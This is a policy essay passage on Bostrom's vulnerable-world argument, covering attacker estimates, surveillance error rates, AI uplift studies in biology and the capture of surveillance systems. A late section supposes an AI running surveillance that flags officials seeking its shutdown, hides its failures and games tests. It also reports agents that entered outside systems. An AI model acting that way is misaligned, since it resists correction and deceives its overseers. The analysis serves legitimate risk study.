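A government can adopt many of these measures on its own, so they avoid the need for consent that blocks worldwide surveillance. In Jervis's terms, the best ones look different from offensive weapons and give rivals no reason to respond.

| Measure | What it achieves if one country acts alone | Likely reaction of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air in public buildings | Protects the people who use them | Little concern |
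| Testing sewage for new pathogens | Earlier warning of outbreaks at home | Little concern; they may want the results |
| Screening DNA orders | Stops domestic suppliers, but buyers can order abroad | Little concern |
| Repairing widely used software | Protects every user, including rivals | Little concern if the repairs are public |
| Secret research on pathogens and vaccines | May prepare the country for an attack | Serious concern, since it resembles a weapons programme |
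| Early government access to powerful hacking models | Finds flaws before others do | Serious concern, since the same model can attack |

Whether a government's defensive research alarms other countries depends largely on how open it is. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, later recalled that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same until he visited their sites in 1991. A government that publishes its vaccine research and invites foreign scientists into its laboratories is less likely to cause this fear, although it may also reveal something useful to an attacker.

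Early access to AI models is harder to make harmless. An intelligence agency that learns of a software flaw can report it to the manufacturer or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreigners. A rival cannot tell which it has done. If only American companies and their partners receive the strongest model, China has reason to fear that its systems will stay unrepaired and that the American government will know where they are weak. Publishing each repair promptly would reduce that fear, but the Americans would still have known about the flaw first.

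## How many people would attack, and could surveillance stop them?

The more people a defence has to stop, the better it has to be. If only a few dozen people in the world were willing and able to make and release a devastating pathogen, a good police force might catch them all, but if there were thousands, even an extremely good one would probably miss somebody. Bostrom thinks thousands of people would be willing. His critics doubt this, and also doubt that such people are becoming more capable, though neither side has much data.

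### Wanting to and being able to

Bostrom gives no data for his suggestion that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual". At one in a million, a world of 8.2 billion would contain 8,200 such people. This figure counts people willing to attack, whether or not they are able to, but in his "easy nukes" story everybody already has the means.

Bostrom argues that people vary so much that, among billions, somebody will do almost anything, however immoral or self-defeating. He expects more people to attack once a first attack has made the idea familiar. He mentions hackers, who have shut down city services for ransom and attacked computers out of political conviction or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

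Airline pilots offer a rough check, because a pilot can kill a planeload of strangers at any time. In 2013 a Mozambican captain deliberately crashed his airliner in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot flew into a French mountain, killing himself and 149 others. The world had roughly 300,000 airline pilots, so two such crashes in a decade is about one for every 1.5 million pilot-years, or one pilot in 50,000 over a thirty-year career. That is much higher than Bostrom's rate, even though airlines screen their pilots. But these men seem mainly to have wanted to die, and crashing one plane is a far smaller act than destroying a city.

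Fewer people would probably be willing to use a more destructive weapon. A nationalist might destroy a foreign capital but has no reason to release a disease that would also kill his own people. An extortionist needs survivors to pay him, and a government can bargain with him. Bostrom gives his figure while discussing people who would each destroy one city, so it may be far too high for a pathogen that could kill billions. The people most likely to release such a pathogen would be members of cults that want to end the world, people with delusions, and people who misjudged how far the disease would spread.

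Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* focuses more on people's ability to cause harm. He asks for data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, and quotes two people who doubted that they are. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a lone person could 2,000 years ago. In 2018 Anders Sandberg reported that an index of weapons' lethality rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

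Some terrible cases fit Kelly's claim. In 2003 a man killed 192 people by setting fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and fire is one of the oldest weapons. However, Sandberg's comparison assumes that the attacker pays the full price. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief pays nothing towards building a bomb. Someone who downloads a program also pays nothing towards making it. Computing may already show the trend Hanson asked for, since a single criminal or small group with modest skills used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026.

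No private attacker has yet come close to Bostrom's threshold of devastation. Mass killing may be harder in practice than it looks, the people who want it may be incompetent, or existing laws and police may work better than most people realize. Any of these explanations would weaken the case for watching everyone. But the record is short, because laboratories have been able to order long pieces of DNA cheaply for only about twenty years.

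### What Aum Shinrikyo managed

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had the will and the money to attempt biological attacks. In the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, including graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of the sect's building, but the strain was too weak to cause disease.

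Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks injured thousands but killed far fewer people than the sect wanted.

Aum was rich and worked on biological weapons for five years but failed, as Hanson's side can fairly point out. Bostrom's side can reply that restraint played no part in the failure, since Aum would probably have used a better weapon if it could have made one, and that a similar group today would have better tools.

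Prosecutors eventually charged nearly 200 members of the sect, or between one and two people per million in a country of 125 million. This is weak support for Bostrom's estimate, because many of them faced lesser charges and the number of willing attackers depends partly on who recruits them. Few of those charged would have tried to kill strangers if they had never met the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara.

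The police also had warnings. Neighbours complained of fumes at the sect's compound in July 1994, and investigators found traces of sarin's breakdown products in the soil there that autumn. But the police were cautious about raiding a registered religious organization, and local forces split responsibility for the case. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the sect expected it and attacked the subway on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the investigation. Universal surveillance would almost certainly have revealed a chemical plant with dozens of workers, but the authorities already had good evidence and acted too late. A person working alone would have left much less evidence.

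### How many plots the police could miss

Suppose all 8,200 of Bostrom's willing attackers are able to attack, and each tries once. A surveillance system that stops 99 per cent of them lets 82 through. If each success kills a million people, 82 million die, about as many as in the Second World War. That is 1 per cent of humanity, well below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold. Without the system, 8,200 such attacks could kill everyone, so surveillance would have saved civilization.

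The same system is almost useless if one successful attack is enough to devastate civilization. If a system misses each plot independently with probability *m*, the chance that none of *N* plots succeeds is (1 − *m*)ᴺ. With 8,200 plots, a 99 per cent chance that none succeeds requires a miss rate of at most about 1.2 per million.

The result changes greatly with the number of people who are both willing and able:

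| Willing and able attackers | Chance that none succeeds if police stop 99% | Miss rate allowed for a 99% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 | Practically zero | 1.2 per million |
| 820 | 0.03% | 12 per million |
| 82 | 44% | 123 per million |
| 8 | 92% | About 1,300 per million |
| 1 | 99% | 10,000 per million (1%) |

The table applies whether few people are willing to attack or few are able to. If one person in a million is willing and one in a hundred of those can make the weapon, 82 people could attack. The number would also be 82 if everyone could make it but only one person in a hundred million wanted to. The distinction matters for policy, though, because controls on DNA orders reduce ability, while helping people leave violent movements reduces willingness.

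Several other inputs are assumptions. Attackers may try more than once if they fail unnoticed, as Aum did. Surveillance may frighten some people out of trying, although Bostrom defines the residual as people whom punishment would not deter. The system stops no attackers in countries that refuse to take part.

The calculation also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. At a 1 per cent failure rate, that would leave civilization almost no chance of surviving all 8,200 attempts. If the same average rate came from a 1 per cent chance that the whole system had a fatal flaw, and the system otherwise caught everybody, civilization would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving them all. Real errors would fall somewhere between these extremes, and plotters who discovered a flaw might tell one another about it.

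New attackers would keep appearing after the first wave. The world has about 130 million births a year, so if one person in a million would attack, it would gain about 130 would-be attackers annually. If surveillance missed 1.2 in every million of them, they would add less than two percentage points to the risk over a century. If it missed 1 per cent, about one a year would succeed.

Nobody could realistically confirm that a surveillance system was good enough for the worst case. Rival governments would have to test it with about 2.5 million staged plots, with no misses, to be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1.2 plots per million.

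### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

A surveillance system can catch more plotters if it flags people on weaker evidence, but it will then flag more innocent people too. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people in a population of 8.2 billion, that is about 8.2 million people, or about 1,000 for each of the 8,200 plotters. If there are only 82 plotters, it is about 100,000 for each.

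Bostrom imagines that a frightened government might jail anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city, which would mean jailing roughly a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Someone flagged by this system would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, so even under that harsh policy the police would have to investigate before making an arrest.

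The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system assesses each person. If it assessed everyone once a year, a 0.1 per cent error rate would produce 8.2 million false alarms a year. If it assessed everyone daily with the same error rate, it would produce that many every day, and the average innocent person would trigger one about every three years. The High-tech Panopticon watches continuously, so it would need a far lower error rate per assessment.

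A second check by officers can clear most of the innocent people whom the software flags. If it clears 99.9 per cent of them, 8,200 remain, about one for each plotter. But officers can also clear a plotter by mistake. If they do so for one plotter in a thousand, that alone is more than 800 times the permitted miss rate of 1.2 per million.

Changing the software's threshold does not solve this. Suppose the software gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of innocent people and plotters form two bell curves of equal width. If it misses 1 per cent of plotters and flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, the centres of the curves are about 5.4 standard deviations apart. To miss only 1.2 plotters per million, the authorities would have to lower the threshold until the software flagged about 24 per cent of innocent people, or nearly two billion. To keep false alarms at 0.1 per cent as well,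 they would need much better software, which separated the centres by about 7.8 standard deviations.

The bell curves are a convenient assumption, and real scores might separate plotters from everyone else better or worse than assumed. A plotter who needs a rare machine may stand out clearly, while one who needs only household materials may look much like anyone else until the last few minutes before an attack.

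### What mass surveillance has caught

The best public evidence on how well mass surveillance works against rare plots comes from the US government's collection of American telephone records, which Edward Snowden revealed. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency with access to classified files, reported on what the programme had achieved.

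The Board knew of no instance where the records had directly helped discover an unknown terrorist plot or disrupt an attack. In the previous seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without them. Much of the programme's other information duplicated what investigators already had.

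In a second report, in July 2014, the Board judged more favourably a programme that collected the communications of selected foreigners abroad. The Board reviewed about thirty cases in which it had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots. Most began with narrow surveillance of a particular person. The contrast suggests investigators gain more from following a good lead than from storing everybody's records.

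This is weaker evidence against the Panopticon than it first appears, because a list of phone calls reveals much less than continuous video, and a lone attacker may never call an accomplice. Few people were planning attacks in the United States in those years, so even a useful programme might have found nothing. But the government had defended the phone programme as an important protection against terrorism, and people with access to the files found very little to support that, so officials who want a far larger system would need better evidence than their own assurances.

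### What AI analysis changes

AI can replace human watchers, and it can also examine video, speech and purchases together, whereas phone records showed little beyond patterns of contact. It could also investigate an alarm cheaply before involving a human officer, for example by checking whether a suspicious bag of chemicals belonged to a gardener. If AI distinguishes plotters from innocent people more clearly, it reduces both missed plotters and false alarms.

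AI surveillance cannot change how rare plotters are. A system that learns from past cases would have very few successful mass-casualty plots to study, and none involving weapons that have not yet been invented. Governments could add staged plots to the training data, but the software might then learn to recognize the habits of the actors. Real attackers would also adapt, and anyone who obtained a copy of the software could adjust their behavior until it no longer flagged them.

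AI also makes shared errors more likely, because copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things, while two human officers may notice different ones. Using models from different developers would help if their mistakes were independent, but models trained on similar data may miss the same things.

Even very good software would do little against a quick attack with ordinary materials, which is the case where Bostrom's argument depends most on surveillance working.

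### Whether AI gives more people the ability

AI may also help the attackers. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards were a precaution and do not show that the models would provide such help.

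Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five harmless laboratory tasks that modelled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

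Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

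So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that those models didn't have a very large effect on these tasks, but weak evidence that they had none.

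The participants' experience helps explain it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices could not always tell. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

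The study does not show that 5 or 6 per cent of Bostrom's 8,200 willing attackers could make a biological weapon. The organizers provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to carry out a whole project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project in secret. But a committed attacker might work for years instead of eight weeks, and might already be a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

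Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biological security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. Better instructions or easier tools might therefore help novices more, even if the models don't improve.

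People with more training may be the greater concern. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans to cause catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have run a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

The models have also improved since the summer of 2025. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also cites research showing that current models can accurately guide a user through reconstructing a known virus. Accurate guidance removes one obstacle that held back Hong's participants, but it does not give anyone the manual skill that laboratory work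 requires. Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI had helped compose complete working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Trained scientists did that work, so it is weak evidence of what an amateur could achieve.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, report a suspicious customer to the police, or withdraw the model. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards with further training, and use the model without telling anybody.

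Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that openly released models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. Because the measures differ, the gap may not have shrunk, and both reflect general ability rather than skill in biology. But on either estimate, models about as capable as those in Hong's trial should have been openly available by the summer of 2026.

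In a 2026 essay for METR, which tests AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial proposes repeating such studies about every six months. If a study found a serious danger, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. He adds that this plan would not work for a model whose release can't be reversed.

Open models also strengthen Bostrom's case for watching individuals, because a company cannot report people who use its model without its knowledge. The Panopticon would show the authorities those users' screens. But open models lag behind closed ones, which gives governments some warning. After a closed model shows a new and dangerous ability, they may have between three months and a year to prepare before many people can use that ability without safeguards. Governments could change the rules on DNA orders in that time, but it is far too short to build a worldwide surveillance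 system.

### Results that would change the estimates

A larger laboratory trial with current models would be useful. METR's essay gives a 15-percentage-point increase in novices' success as an example of a result that would change the assessment. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and finding people able to run such a study is harder than finding the money. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding and could pay for many such trials.

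Even a large effect would not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial finding that AI made novices five times as successful with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought an attacker would still face other obstacles.

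Hanson and other sceptics should also worry more if police find more lone attackers with working biological weapons, or if the damage done by small groups rises steadily over several decades. A single near miss by an amateur would be stronger evidence than another high score on a written biology test, because it would show that the same person was both willing and able to attack.

Supporters of universal surveillance should lose confidence if capable open models circulate for years and investigators find hardly anyone trying to misuse them, or if trials with trained biologists also find little benefit from AI. They should also lose confidence if an independent board with access to the files examines an AI surveillance system and finds that it uncovered no previously unknown plots, as the American board found with phone records.

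Governments could also test detection directly by staging realistic plots. If a system caught all of 300 staged plots, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar plots. That would be strong evidence for surveillance if only one or two people in the world could make the weapon. If 82 people could, a system that missed 1 per cent of plots would probably still let at least one of them succeed.

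## Can a defensive surveillance system be turned into a weapon?

A surveillance system that caught nearly every plotter would also be worth capturing. Whoever controlled it could find people, hide from the police or send the police after the wrong person. Nobody has built anything on the scale of Bostrom's Panopticon, but intruders have taken over telephone taps and street cameras that governments relied on for their own protection. Israel reportedly used Tehran's cameras to help kill Iran's supreme leader in February 2026.

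Bostrom (2019) suggests only that there may be no fundamental barrier to a surveillance system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant to being subverted". Yet he wants it to stop plotters with almost perfect reliability. A system that missed only one plotter in a million could still do more harm than good if a hostile power took it over once in a generation.

### What each part is worth to an intruder

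The Panopticon has four main parts, and each would give an intruder something different.

| Part | What it gives the defender | What it would give whoever captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors: cameras, microphones and location data | A view of people preparing an attack | A live view of soldiers, officials and dissidents, including their private conversations |
| Identity records: names, faces, addresses, contacts and lists of suspects | The name of the person on the screen and of the people he meets | Lists of targets, the names of undercover officers, and a warning to any spy or plotter whom the police have noticed |
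| Software that flags suspects | A short list of people for officers to check | A way to exempt accomplices, frame opponents or bury officers in false alarms |
| Enforcement: officers, police units and drones | The means to stop an attack | Armed force against chosen people, or a police force that stays at home during an attack |

In the situation Bostrom fears, an intruder who can change the system's software is much more dangerous than one who can only spy by reading its sensors and records, because he can make a pathogen while the system reports that nothing is wrong. He could also hide plotters among false alarms. If he adjusted the software to flag 1 per cent of innocent people instead of 0.1 per cent, officers would face 82 million false alarms instead of 8.2 million.

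An intruder who controlled the flagging software might not need to break into the enforcement system, because he could use false alarms to send police after someone. In 2017 a hoax caller with no access to any police computer told police in Wichita, Kansas, that a man was holding hostages at a particular address, and an officer shot dead an unarmed man who came to the door. The intruder's false alarms could be much more convincing, with video to support them.

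In the best-documented real cases, intruders mainly read information. These cases show how easily outsiders can turn a state's sensors and records against it, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone could take command of its police.

### The Athens telephone taps

Shortly before the Olympic Games of August 2004, intruders began tapping the mobile phones of Greece's leaders. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) lists about 100 victims, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. The intruders used a wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges that was meant for police with a court warrant.

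The taps ran for about seven months. Technicians found them in March 2005 while investigating a fault that had stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone's chief executive ordered the unauthorized software removed immediately, which probably warned the intruders. The next day the company's head of network planning died in an apparent suicide, though nobody has established that he was involved. That July, as part of routine work, the company destroyed a set of visitors' books and some access logs that investigators might have used. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account, investigators still did not know who the intruders were.

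The Greek case raises a problem for Bostrom's suggestion that governments build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused, because intruders used Vodafone's wiretapping function before the police did. Vodafone had received the function in a 2003 upgrade but had not bought the separate software for managing lawful taps. The decree setting out Greece's procedure for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, the same day the company told the government about the unlawful taps. An unused system also gets less attention, because there are no officers using it to notice if it behaves oddly.

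Spinellis later noted that the computer scientist Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in interception functions become attractive targets. The researcher Steven Bellovin agreed but stressed keeping logs and following procedures, both of which Spinellis had found badly lacking. Bellovin's point leaves more room for a safe system, because a company can improve its logs without removing the interception function.

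### Salt Typhoon

The United States had a similar problem twenty years later. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

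The list of people the FBI was watching may have been the most valuable item to a foreign intelligence service, because it could show which spies the FBI had discovered and which it had missed. The service could then use the FBI's own records to help the discovered spies escape.

The public evidence does not show that the hackers took over the wiretapping systems and chose their own targets, as the intruders in Athens did. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers may have been after surveillance programmes aimed at foreign agents, but that officials thought the hackers wanted broader access to the country's telecommunications. After months of investigation, officials did not know how many victims there were or whether the hackers still had access.

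Investigators call the campaign Salt Typhoon. China's Ministry of State Security reportedly runs it, according to *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign* (Singh, 2026), though China denies this. The US Treasury planned sanctions over the hacking in December 2025 but dropped them to protect improving relations with Beijing. That month, investigators found that the hackers had also reached the email accounts of congressional staff.

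*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the country's telecommunications networks had created a "perilous" situation. In March 2026 the FBI found suspicious activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, could not establish whether this was connected to Salt Typhoon.

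The United States is among the richest and most technically capable countries, and it believed it knew who had attacked it, but it still gave up a planned punishment for the sake of an unrelated deal. This matters for any system shared by rival powers, because a government that wanted to capture a rival's surveillance system might reasonably expect little punishment for trying.

### Street cameras at war

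Armies now use captured cameras to find people and vehicles. In 2022 hackers who supported Ukraine watched Russian military helicopters through cameras in occupied Crimea and gave Ukrainian forces the location of an air base, according to *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적"⋯전쟁 정보망 된 민간 CCTV* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. In 2024 Russia used webcams in residential areas of Kyiv to choose missile targets and improve the missiles' accuracy.

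Many of these cameras belonged to ordinary people who did not know the cameras had military value. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* describes a poultry farmer in northern Israel who noticed that the settings on the camera above his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. Hackers had been using such a camera to follow Israeli security forces near the Lebanese border.

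Tehran's camera network is closer to the Panopticon, because the Iranian government built it to control its own population. The government installed tens of thousands of cameras in response to waves of protest, and it uses facial recognition in the subway to identify women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf.

On 28 February 2026 Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, cites an intelligence official who knew about the operation and a person briefed on it. The person briefed said that Israel had controlled almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and copied their data to its own servers. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms helped identify people's addresses, their routes to work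 and who protected them.

Both sources were anonymous, and the Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the reporters. A former Israeli security official told them that such operations draw on many kinds of intelligence, including undercover agents and bugged conversations. The cameras helped Israel find Khamenei, but nobody outside the operation can say whether it would have failed without them.

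Iran's leaders had several warnings that Tehran's surveillance cameras could be used against them. Hackers released footage from a Tehran prison in 2021, and in 2022 they claimed to have broken into more than 5,000 of the city's cameras. During the war of June 2025, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used the cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. That September, a senior member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled every camera at Tehran's intersections. The government kept the cameras, presumably because it still needed them against protesters.

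A purpose-built Panopticon should be harder to hack than a chicken farmer's webcam or Iran's old and often pirated software. Better precautions help. Since 2022, Ukraine has found about 40,000 risky cameras and secured or disconnected them. But a worldwide system would include countries with the same difficulties as Iran, and its designers could not count on every government to maintain the equipment.

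Even a network with no connection to the internet depends on its staff, and the Associated Press points out that one disloyal insider can be enough to compromise it. If the Panopticon had 700,000 officers drawn at random from a population in which one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that at least one officer belonged to it would be about 50 per cent. Careful screening would reduce this chance, and an officer who could see only a few recordings could do limited damage. An engineer with access to the whole system would be much more dangerous.

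### Whose side is a capability on?

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Cyberweapons Have No Allegiance* that a government cannot keep a spying capability to itself, because technology "cannot distinguish based on morality, nationality, or legality". Friends and enemies use the same phones, computers and networks, so a weakness that lets the police listen also lets criminals and foreign spies listen.

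Schneier gives the Athens taps as one example. Another is a device for intercepting mobile phones that was once an FBI secret. By the time he wrote, dozens were operating around Washington, and nobody could say who was running them all. The Chinese government and criminals were also using a secret US National Security Agency technique for breaking into computers, and a private company was selling it to any government that would pay. Schneier concludes that societies must choose between making communications secure for everyone and leaving them vulnerable to everyone.

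Schneier was opposing proposals by American and British leaders to guarantee their governments access to encrypted messages. The Panopticon would not need weakened encryption, because its cameras could see people's screens. A government could leave all existing encryption in place and encrypt the recordings just as strongly. Schneier's choice between security and surveillance is therefore too stark for this case.

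A government can also keep a capability to itself for a time, and a head start of several years may be worth having. But the Panopticon would need a place to decrypt and analyse its recordings. Anyone who captured that place could read the messages of bankers, generals and ministers as they typed them, however good their encryption was. Schneier's broader warning still applies there, because an intruder could use the computers as well as the police could.

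### Intruders with better tools

AI removes an important protection against captured cameras, the shortage of people to watch them. Analysts estimate that the world has more than a billion security cameras. If they all ran continuously, they would record at least 24 billion hours of video a day, which would take three billion people working eight-hour shifts to watch. Schneier told the Los Angeles Times that hackers once needed people to work out where a target was, but AI can now do much of this automatically. A search that took teams of analysts weeks or months can now take moments.

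AI may also help intruders break into a surveillance system. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers, including groups associated with governments, are using AI in real cyberattacks. That evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how people misuse their own products but not every attack that follows.

It is much less clear whether AI gives intruders an overall advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might change each one. He found that it would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. He calls his assessments preliminary and does not think the subject has a single answer.

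The design of a surveillance network matters as much as the quality of anyone's AI. He argues that attackers need only one success, but also that they have to penetrate every layer of defence. The first point favours the attacker if a single flaw opens the network's central database. The second favours the defender if an intruder must separately defeat the cameras, the database and the police.

### An AI that already has the keys

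A different danger is that the AI running the system might pursue aims its owners did not intend. Passwords and firewalls would offer no protection, because the government would already have given the AI the sensors, the identity records and the job of deciding whom the police should investigate.

Such an AI could misuse the surveillance system without hating anyone. Suppose its developers trained it to minimize the number of successful attacks. It might learn that officials who want to shut the system down threaten that goal, and begin to flag them as suspects. It might also learn to stop recording attacks it had failed to prevent. The officers who checked its alarms would see only the video it sent them, so they might have trouble noticing either behavior.

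Testing the AI beforehand may not reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. This weakens the proposal that governments check a surveillance system by staging fake plots. An AI that could distinguish fake plots from real ones might report every fake plot and ignore a real one. But the finding concerns general-purpose models in safety tests, and nobody has shown that surveillance software behaves this way.

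In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by laboratories entered the computer systems of outside organizations. The laboratories had developed these agents and had good reason to control them, so the incidents show that an intrusion can start without a hostile government or criminal directing it.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI could capture a state's defences. To use a national surveillance system as a weapon, an agent that had entered the network would still have to stay in control while officials looked for it, understand how the parts worked together, and get people or machines to carry out its orders. The incidents do not show that any agent could do all this. Nor do they show that any agent was trying to gain lasting power, since an agent may enter a forbidden system only because doing so helps it finish a task.

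The two dangers call for different precautions. Better network security would help against an intruder who uses AI, but would do little about an AI that the government had put in charge. To guard against the second danger, the government would need to limit what the AI could do and keep a way to check its work without relying on the AI.

### Stronger defences and separate parts

Defenders will also have AI, which they can use to find flaws before an intruder does, as Mozilla did with its browser, and to watch for unusual activity on their own networks. Lohn adds that defenders choose how to lay out their networks, an advantage that people defending against an invading army seldom have.

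The freedom tags would be the hardest part of the system to update. If a security update reached 99.9 per cent of eight billion tags, eight million would remain vulnerable. But a flaw in the central computers could expose everyone, while a flaw in one tag would expose its wearer and the people nearby. A sensible government would therefore protect the central computers first and assume that intruders already controlled some of the tags.

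The system's operators would also face a difficult choice whenever they suspected an intrusion. If the system protects the world from a pathogen, they could not safely shut it down for even an hour while engineers investigated, and plotters who knew this might stage an intrusion to provoke a shutdown. But keeping the system running might leave a spy or a hostile AI in control.

Another precaution is to keep the sensors separate from enforcement. The computers that watch people could not send a drone or lock a door, and a human officer in another organization would have to confirm each alarm independently. This would make it much harder for an AI that ran the cameras to use force. It would also help against a small group of hackers who had no weapons of their own.

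Separating surveillance from weapons would not have saved Khamenei. Israel had its own weapons, so it did not need Tehran's traffic cameras to control any. Separation therefore protects people much better from an intruder without an army than from a rival state. It also delays the response to a threat, which could be fatal in the "easy nukes" scenario.

Keeping less data would help too. If each camera erased its recordings after a day, an intruder who broke in on Friday could not look up where a general had been on Monday. But an intruder who stayed in the system could copy each day's recordings before they were erased. According to the Associated Press's source, Israel copied data from Tehran's cameras for years, so it could have kept recordings long after the Iranians erased theirs.

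Governments could also require several independent parties to approve each use of the system, as in structured transparency, but this offers little protection if those parties join the same conspiracy. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear attack. The coup collapsed within days, and no one launched a nuclear attack.

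### One system or twenty

Bostrom warns that a world government could create a "single point of failure", because whoever captured it might rule everyone permanently. The natural remedy in a world of several powers is many separate surveillance systems.

Suppose a single global system has a 2 per cent chance of capture each year, and twenty independent systems, each covering a twentieth of humanity, have the same chance individually. The chance that intruders capture at least one of the twenty in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Over ten years it is about 98 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the global system.

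On average, though, both arrangements expose the same number of people. The global system has a 2 per cent chance each year of exposing all eight billion, which is an average of 160 million a year. Each of the twenty smaller systems has a 2 per cent chance of exposing 400 million, so together they also average 160 million a year. Captures are more frequent with twenty systems, but each exposes only a twentieth of the population, and the chance that intruders capture all twenty independent systems in the same year is practically zero.

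Which is better depends on what the captors do:

- *Harm in proportion to the people exposed.* If captors blackmail or kill a fixed share of the people they can see, the two arrangements are equally bad on average.
- *Total capture is especially bad.* If captors of a global system could rule forever because no free country remained, twenty systems are much safer.
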